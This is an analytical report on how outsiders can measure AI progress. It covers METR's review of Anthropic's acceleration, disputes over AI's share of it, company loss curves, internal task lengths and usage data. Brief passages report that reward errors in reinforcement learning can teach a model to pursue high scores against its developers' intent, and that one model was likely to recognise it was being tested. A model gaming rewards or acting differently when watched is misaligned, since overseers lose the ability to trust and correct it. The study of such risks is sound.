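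LMArena tightened its rules after the Llama 4 episode and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental model. It rejected the study's recommendation to publish the scores of unreleased variants, saying that nobody outside could test them, but agreed to change how it chose which models to show. Meta's 27 variants became known only because the researchers had collected the site's data themselves. Outsiders have no comparable way to count the variants a company tests on its own computers.

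### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they also reviewed employee surveys. Anthropic also supplied measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

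Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records for the scores. The records also included the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place internal models on the same timeline as public ones.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

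The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which METR calls AECI. Anthropic started from Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are private, so outsiders can't rerun them. The index included about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data. Only a few tests connect the public models to the private benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. The private tests give Anthropic more ways to tell its strongest models apart, although METR noted that they too are increasingly saturated.

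### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including evidence that Anthropic removed from the report.

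The published part of the case is the AECI trend. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times, Anthropic would have made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the published scores alone aren't enough to support the conclusion.

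The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. A change of that size can come entirely from a different estimate of the earlier pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous commenter who redrew METR's chart uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year. If that figure were right in both cases, the earlier pace would be about 15 points a year at a ratio of 1.9 and about 21 at a ratio of 1.4.

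METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its models were already improving faster than the AECI record suggests, and the figure of 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores exaggerate their past progress and Anthropic's series is the more trustworthy guide. An analyst could begin to tell which is right by testing older models from several developers on new tasks that nobody had trained for.

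The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The writer argues that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's trend didn't change then, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, covers most of OpenAI's fast phase, so adding OpenAI's models would raise the old pace and lower the ratio even if every score were accurate.

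This account fits the public scores well, and Anthropic's move into the lead doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. If it is right, an important part of the acceleration came from a training method that people had already invented, rather than from AI's help with research. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the biggest jump, to human research, and said the models of the time had not significantly helped the people involved. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then.

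### What internal models add to the trend

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes that argument much harder to maintain. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document on its Haiku model.

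Analysts need the latest models to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If Anthropic's pace was 15 points a year until October 2025 and then rose to 29, a model in April 2026 would score 7 points above the old trend. A single jump of 7 points in April would produce the same score. By October 2026, the faster pace would put a new model 14 points above the old trend, while the single jump would still put it 7 above. That 7-point difference is about as wide as the interval around a typical public score, so an analyst would want several models from late 2026 to tell which had happened. METR had such models, but outsiders had few at the time.

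nostalgebraist argues that nobody needs internal models to see a change in Anthropic's trend in late 2025, since it appears in ordinary ECI. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's point. The public scores show that something changed, but the most recent internal scores are what favour a lasting change of pace over a jump.

The commenter dprkay found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and a faster trend afterwards also fits, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for staff to benefit from the new model, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

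| Data and method | Rate relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit to AECI | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR's fit with all developers' models | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz | About 1.7× |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63× |
| dprkay's fit with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69× |
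| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

All of these figures are above 1, which is decent evidence that Anthropic's pace increased. But most of them use the same scores, so they aren't independent. An error in how Anthropic linked its private benchmarks to the public ones could affect nearly every row.

dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. These may be different versions of the same models. An unreleased model therefore isn't always far ahead of what the public can use, and a count of internal models says little about the size of the gap.

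### Anthropic's public and private wording

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic didn't yet believe that it had doubled the speed. METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

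The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with Anthropic's best guess for the speed-up but didn't show how close that guess was to 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the first condition as capabilities advancing, or being about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research, rather than to more compute or other inputs. A figure of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is practically the same as 2, so a reader who knew it would have asked whether Anthropic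 had already met the first condition.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

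Public statements therefore lagged the private estimate by up to three months, at a time when METR thinks progress was about twice as fast as its earlier rate. Someone who relied on Anthropic's August wording would have understood the direction reasonably well but had a poor idea of how soon models might reach the threshold.

### How much readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but couldn't describe. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

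Some of the redactions cover points in dispute. One Anthropic researcher gave METR a "favored interpretation" of the acceleration, but the published quotation gives it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that the researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but not what it was or whether it is the same as nostalgebraist's.

Of these claims, the AECI trend requires the least trust from readers, because METR published a chart that others can redraw, as dprkay did, and Epoch's public index shows a change at around the same time. Readers still have to accept that Anthropic scored its internal models correctly.

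METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, but that claim is much harder to check. Sam McCandlish's upper limit for most of the 2026 models is consistent with it, but the limit may not cover the Mythos and Fable models, which matter most to the trend.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration requires the most trust. METR called it subjective and substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that the reasons for it are redacted. Seeing the evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine them. The company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

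METR's judgement deserves real weight because METR seems to have reported honestly what it saw. McCandlish wrote of personally agreeing with many of its conclusions, and METR reported criticisms that the company can't have welcomed. According to Mowshowitz, its staff also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. None of this shows that METR weighed the evidence correctly, which outsiders can test only where they have their own data.

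### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The published evidence for AI's role is mostly what employees told METR. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

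Cotra shows how a figure of 12 for individuals could be consistent with a figure of 2 for the company. Capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2 to 3. Better methods require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally and research compute stays on its old path, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10.

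The first step depends on the split between compute and algorithms, which outsiders can't measure well. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms add 3×, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before, rather than 2 to 3 times. Squaring 3.5 gives a labour speed-up of about 12, before allowing for the scarcity of ideas. The match with the Slack polls is interesting, but other plausible inputs could give quite different answers.

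Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied economic models to this figure. If a line of code was worth as much as before, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had been more sceptical earlier in 2026. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast.

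Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers more productive but disputes how much of the resulting progress AI should get credit for. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute at the same time. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt:

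rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that AI multiplies effective labour by K. With the same chips as before, one extra chip now adds K^0.55 times as much progress as it used to. If the price of chips and the value of progress haven't changed, the company should keep adding chips until that advantage disappears, which happens when research compute has also grown K-fold. Progress is then faster by:

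K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of this gain and research compute 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the total acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The other 20 percent is still attributed to the causes METR already set aside.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve this objection. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take up only a minority of research and development compute spending, so compute for experiments could have grown faster while final runs stayed on trend.

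### Testing Tadepalli's assumptions

The assumption of a constant chip price is doubtful. Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term computing power in 2026, and chips given to researchers can't serve paying customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, the company would add far fewer chips, and AI would be credited with about 80 percent of the joint gain instead of 55. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli reaches the same figure and concedes that the price probably isn't constant.

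The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also uncertain. A company that divides its budget well should spend on staff and research compute in rough proportion to their weights. Tadepalli infers from Epoch AI's cost estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which would push labour's weight below 0.55 and reduce AI's share further. With a labour weight of 0.4, for example, AI's share would be 32 percent. Epoch AI can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so this check isn't possible for Anthropic. Labour's weight would have to be about 0.9 to restore most of METR's figure, which would put AI's share at 72 percent.

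Anthropic's accounts provide a partial test of whether it increased its research compute faster than before. The company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, an average of $1.7 billion a quarter, and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If spending had kept growing at the rate between 2024 and 2025, it would have been a little over $5 billion that quarter, so actual spending was about 1.9 times the trend. You estimates longer-term growth of about 4× a year, and actual spending was only about 1.2 times that trend. In either case, some of the excess went on higher prices.

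Under Tadepalli's assumptions, research compute would have to be 2 to 3 times its earlier trend to produce Cotra's 2- to 3-fold improvement in methods. The spending totals allow for that if research took a larger share of the chips. A rise from 40 to 60 percent would put research compute at about 1.8 to 2.8 times its earlier trend. But the same totals would fit a company that used nearly all the additional chips to serve its fast-growing customer base, leaving research compute close to its earlier trend. METR's finding that experiment compute wouldn't be a significant bottleneck over the next year fits both cases equally well.

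The table shows how much depends on this. It assumes methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and keeps Tadepalli's weights and METR's 20 percent for other causes.

| Research compute relative to its earlier trend | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| On trend | 80 percent |
| 1.5 times | 64 percent |
| 2 times | 53 percent |
| 2.5 times | 44 percent |

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the chips, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division instead estimates what would happen if AI kept helping but someone limited research compute. In the example with a 2.5-fold improvement, holding research compute to its old trend would reduce the gain to about 1.7-fold.

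To settle the factual part, analysts would need Anthropic's quarterly research compute, excluding final training runs, from early 2024 to October 2026. Anthropic has published how it allocated compute at one point in time, but that isn't enough to tell whether research compute rose above its earlier trend.

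## How useful are the figures companies publish about themselves?

Between September and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published some internal data that outsiders had been missing. Each company chose what to measure and when to publish, and outsiders can check very little of the data.

| Series | What it measures | Period | Scale | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI-led research | Share of research and development that Claude leads | One snapshot, September 2026 | Percent of work | Not yet, but Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators |
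| Anthropic's compute allocation | How the company divides its computing power | One snapshot, September 2026 | Shares of compute | Not yet, but the same plan covers it |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Error in predicting text from OpenAI's own code | 2022 to November 2026 | Loss per token | No, because the test text is private |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Error in predicting text | March 2023 to November 2026 | Anthropic's own loss scale | No, because the pretrained models are private |
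| OpenAI's and Google's task lengths | Longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time in company work | June to October 2026 for OpenAI | Human working time | No, because the work is private |

### Anthropic's September metrics

Anthropic published three measurements on 17 September, a few days after Dario Amodei called on frontier developers to slow down together. One is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a distinction between work on which AI collaborates with people and work that AI leads by making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Another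 metric covers how well Anthropic can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do on its systems.

The 26 percent figure is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. Suppose it measures the share of time people would otherwise have spent on the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. That is too little to explain the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated. If METR is right that AI caused most of that doubling, AI must also be helping a great deal with work that people still lead.

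The share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26 percent of the tasks but only about 3 percent of the hours. Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other labs could use them, but two labs could still disagree about who led a project if Claude wrote the plan and a researcher approved it.

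The remaining metric, compute allocation, is relevant to the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration. A second snapshot using the same categories would begin to show whether research compute has grown unusually fast. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, so the September values could serve as a baseline.

Some computing is hard to classify. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its compute for improving capabilities, 10 percent for training models to follow instructions more reliably, and the rest for customers and safety research. It could report 40 or 50 percent for capabilities. If it reported 40 percent one year and 50 percent the next, the share would appear to grow by a quarter, even if its use of compute hadn't changed. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose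 a standard definition that excludes narrowly defined safety work and product development. In doubtful cases they prefer to count an activity as capabilities work, so that companies can't avoid a limit by relabelling it. That is sensible for a limit, but an analyst who used the resulting figure to estimate research compute would get too high a number.

Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Outsiders can verify a company's total compute better than they can verify how the company divides it among uses, because power bills and chip counts don't show what the chips were used for.

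### What pretraining loss measures

To measure pretraining loss, a company gives a model a text that it didn't train on and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The definitions are:

loss = average of −ln p over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08. The values of −ln p are about 0.69, 1.61 and 2.53. The loss is their average, about 1.6, which gives a perplexity of about 5. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

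Loss per token and perplexity depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 1,600 for both. If one model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 800 longer ones, the first model has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5, and the second has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. If the passage had 4,000 characters, both models would have a loss of 0.4 per character.

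The choice of test text also affects the results, and changing the units can't correct for it. Routine computer code is easier to predict than a novel, and a model trained on a lot of code will do relatively well on code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual test text mixes many kinds of language, whether or not developers say so, and introduces a public benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 separate kinds of text. Anyone can check results on public test texts, unlike those on OpenAI's private text, but developers may train on the public ones.

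### OpenAI's curve

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), it shows the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an internal model from November.

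METR fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, the internal model is a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz raises several doubts about OpenAI's curve. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. This affects changes in loss between models less than the level of each loss, because every model predicts the same passages. An unusually hard passage raises all the losses, so its effect partly cancels out when an analyst compares two models. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

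OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the curve for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. If it split the test text into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss on GPT-4's scale would be about 0.86 instead of 0.904, a difference equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Early progress would then look faster, and the later acceleration would be closer to fourfold than sevenfold. The tokeniser change came in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so steeply in 2026.

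OpenAI may have trained its newer models on more code resembling the test text, and this possibility is harder to rule out. If so, their loss would have fallen further on this text than on others. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

Pachocki's article also connects loss to capability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises it as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that readers should expect further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI's internal loss kept falling at METR's fitted rate, it would enter that range around February 2027 and reach the lower end about six weeks later. The capabilities are harder to predict than the dates, and in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that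 nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve. 机器之心 lists the values for individual models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss on its developer's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
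| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, and much of the change comes from internal models. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The best internal model reached 0.225 in November, so the recent rate is about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier one, although seven months is a short period for such a comparison. The best released model, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237, about halfway from Mythos Preview to that internal model. The internal model from August was already at 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later.

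Anthropic and OpenAI report loss in different units, so Anthropic's lower values don't mean that its models predict text better. Analysts can partly get around this by comparing percentage changes. Counting internal models, OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by about a fifth a year and Anthropic's by about a sixth. This comparison is still rough, because every text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and a text with more of it leaves less room for improvement.

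The companies could link the two scales without releasing their test texts. Each could run the same few open-weight models on its own text and publish the losses per character. Analysts could then compare the difficulty of the two texts, much as they use shared benchmarks to place models on a capability index.

### What loss leaves out

Pachocki argues that loss summarises broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and can provide early warning of new abilities before anyone has a test for them. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also thinks it is a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent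 gains.

Kaplan objects to using loss as a shared limit on AI development, first because loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o3 but has a lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

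The most serious problem for measuring progress is that a model's loss and its capabilities can improve at very different rates. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining strength differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. An analyst who had only the loss curve would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Loss can also exaggerate progress. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, while its capability scores haven't accelerated by nearly as much.

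Outsiders can study the problem directly in open-weight models by running the pretrained models on texts they choose. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same for code, web pages and other pretraining text. A loss curve would therefore not show about half of the progress in these models. Ivanov doesn't know whether the share is similar for closed models, whose developers may use far more reinforcement learning.

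Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. They could change how they finish a training run, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The final product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. But to lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. The values up to November 2026 are less exposed to this problem because no limit depended on them when the companies trained the models. Later values may be harder to trust if developers adopt Pachocki's proposal.

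The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, misaligned behaviour was rarer in the stronger ones, with the score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. If developers responded as Kaplan expects, loss would stay near the limit while capability kept rising, and the curve would be a much less useful measure of progress.

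### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task AI can handle in their own work. Analysts express this as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes with a given probability. Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare the companies' figures, at 80 percent success, with time horizons derived from benchmarks for the same models.

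Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's ratio is only 33 when both horizons are for the same model. The lower ratio is fairer, since OpenAI's staff weren't using a rival's best model for the work that OpenAI measured.

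Even for the same model, the two sides measure different things. The benchmark figure is an indirect estimate that converts a model's score on Epoch's capability index into hours, using the past relationship between the index and METR's time horizons. Small errors in the score become large errors in hours. If the horizon doubled with every five index points, an error of 7 points would change the estimate by a factor of 2.6.

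The tasks also differ. Benchmark designers choose self-contained tasks that a program can score, while company work involves unclear goals, unfamiliar tools and other people's code. Naam regards this as the main reason benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. The same job may also count as a shorter task inside a company, because an employee who knows the company's code can finish it sooner than a skilled outsider.

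Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15 percent of them are, because the instructions are wrong or necessary data are missing. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones. On a typical S-shaped curve, if a model's horizon at 80 percent success is a fifth of its horizon at 50 percent, its horizon at 94 percent is about a fifth of its horizon at 80 percent. The internal figure would then be a fifth of the model's 80 percent horizon on possible tasks. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent success at any task length.

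Correcting a fivefold error from impossible tasks and a 2.6-fold error from the conversion would reduce the ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 2.5. Both errors would have to inflate the ratio, and nobody has shown that either is that large. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons are much too long for everyday research work. But the factor of 33 isn't a reliable correction, so dividing other models' horizons by it isn't justified.

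Naam's claim about the trend may be more important. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based estimates did. A change in the tasks could explain this, because staff may give better models harder and less well-defined work of the same length. The success rate would then rise slowly even if the models were improving fast. To test this, OpenAI could give each new model the same sample of June tasks. It could also run its models on METR's tasks and let METR time skilled outsiders on some of OpenAI's tasks.

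Naam's article uses almost no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published equally detailed figures. One reply to the article is that Anthropic may be far ahead, but outsiders can't judge that until Anthropic publishes a comparable series.

### What self-selected figures can support

A complete series is much more useful than a single figure because readers can use it to test the company's argument. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to argue for common limits based on loss. Kaplan then used the same data to show that such a limit would have stopped a weaker model before a stronger one. Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26 percent of its research gives only a single figure, so readers can't test it in a similar way.

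Figures also deserve more trust when publishing them works against the company's interests. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss curve gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and the internal task lengths make OpenAI's models look far less capable than benchmarks do. Other disclosures help the company that makes them. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that laws should apply to large developers from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ supports that position. The statement may well be accurate, but a list of the models with their compute would have supported the position equally well and been far more useful to analysts.

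Comparisons between companies need the most caution. On AECI, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. Some of the lead may come from that difference.

Changes within one company's series are safer to use, as long as the company keeps the same test and definitions. OpenAI's loss fell so far in 2026 that the known doubts about the curve make the size of the acceleration more uncertain than whether it happened. Analysts will learn more if OpenAI commits, before it knows the results, to publishing further values on the same text. Otherwise, if no new value appeared in early 2027, outsiders couldn't tell whether progress had slowed, OpenAI had become more worried about its competitors, or it had simply neglected to update the chart.

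## What can outsiders learn about how AI is used?

Companies scored higher for transparency about use than about inputs in the 2025 transparency index, and OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish statistics on what people do with ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these statistics are percentages, so an analyst can look up the share of ChatGPT messages that concern writing, but not how many such messages people send. To find out how fast AI is spreading, analysts have to combine several sources that cover different people and count different things.

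### The main sources

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks the tasks people bring to Claude. Earlier editions each sampled a single week. The March 2026 edition, for instance, drew on a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day. It released one set of monthly figures for the API and another for chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed its last update as 26 June.

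OpenAI's equivalent is Signals. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) contains the current tables, which anyone may download and reuse with credit. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces the newest part, which covers 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. For the first version of Signals, OpenAI classified 100,000 consumer messages a month from adults' accounts.

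Two American panels provide data that don't come from the AI companies. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a year of ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 adults who agreed to share them. The data include 3.4 million conversations, or about one a week per person. Stewart describes Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer, which uses metadata from Epoch's own panel on about 1,660 messages per member. Metadata can show when and how often people use a product without revealing what they wrote.

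Services such as OpenRouter give software developers a single connection to many companies' models. These services can count tokens the same way across competing models, which no AI company can do alone. But the counts exclude people who use a chat app and large customers that buy directly from an AI company.

Population surveys cover users of every product, as well as people who use none. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports that 19 percent of American adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8 percent in March, based on polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Web traffic provides a check on surveys that doesn't depend on people's memory. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses records of visits to chatbot sites from the data company Similarweb, but these don't include requests sent through an API.

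| Source | Sample | Period | Unit | What outsiders can get | What they can't get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Claude chat, Cowork and direct API use | Spring 2026 | Conversation | Monthly breakdowns, as data files | Conversations and total volumes |
| Signals, by Chatterji and colleagues | Adults' consumer ChatGPT messages | From July 2024 | Message | Shares and rankings, as data files | Messages and total volumes |
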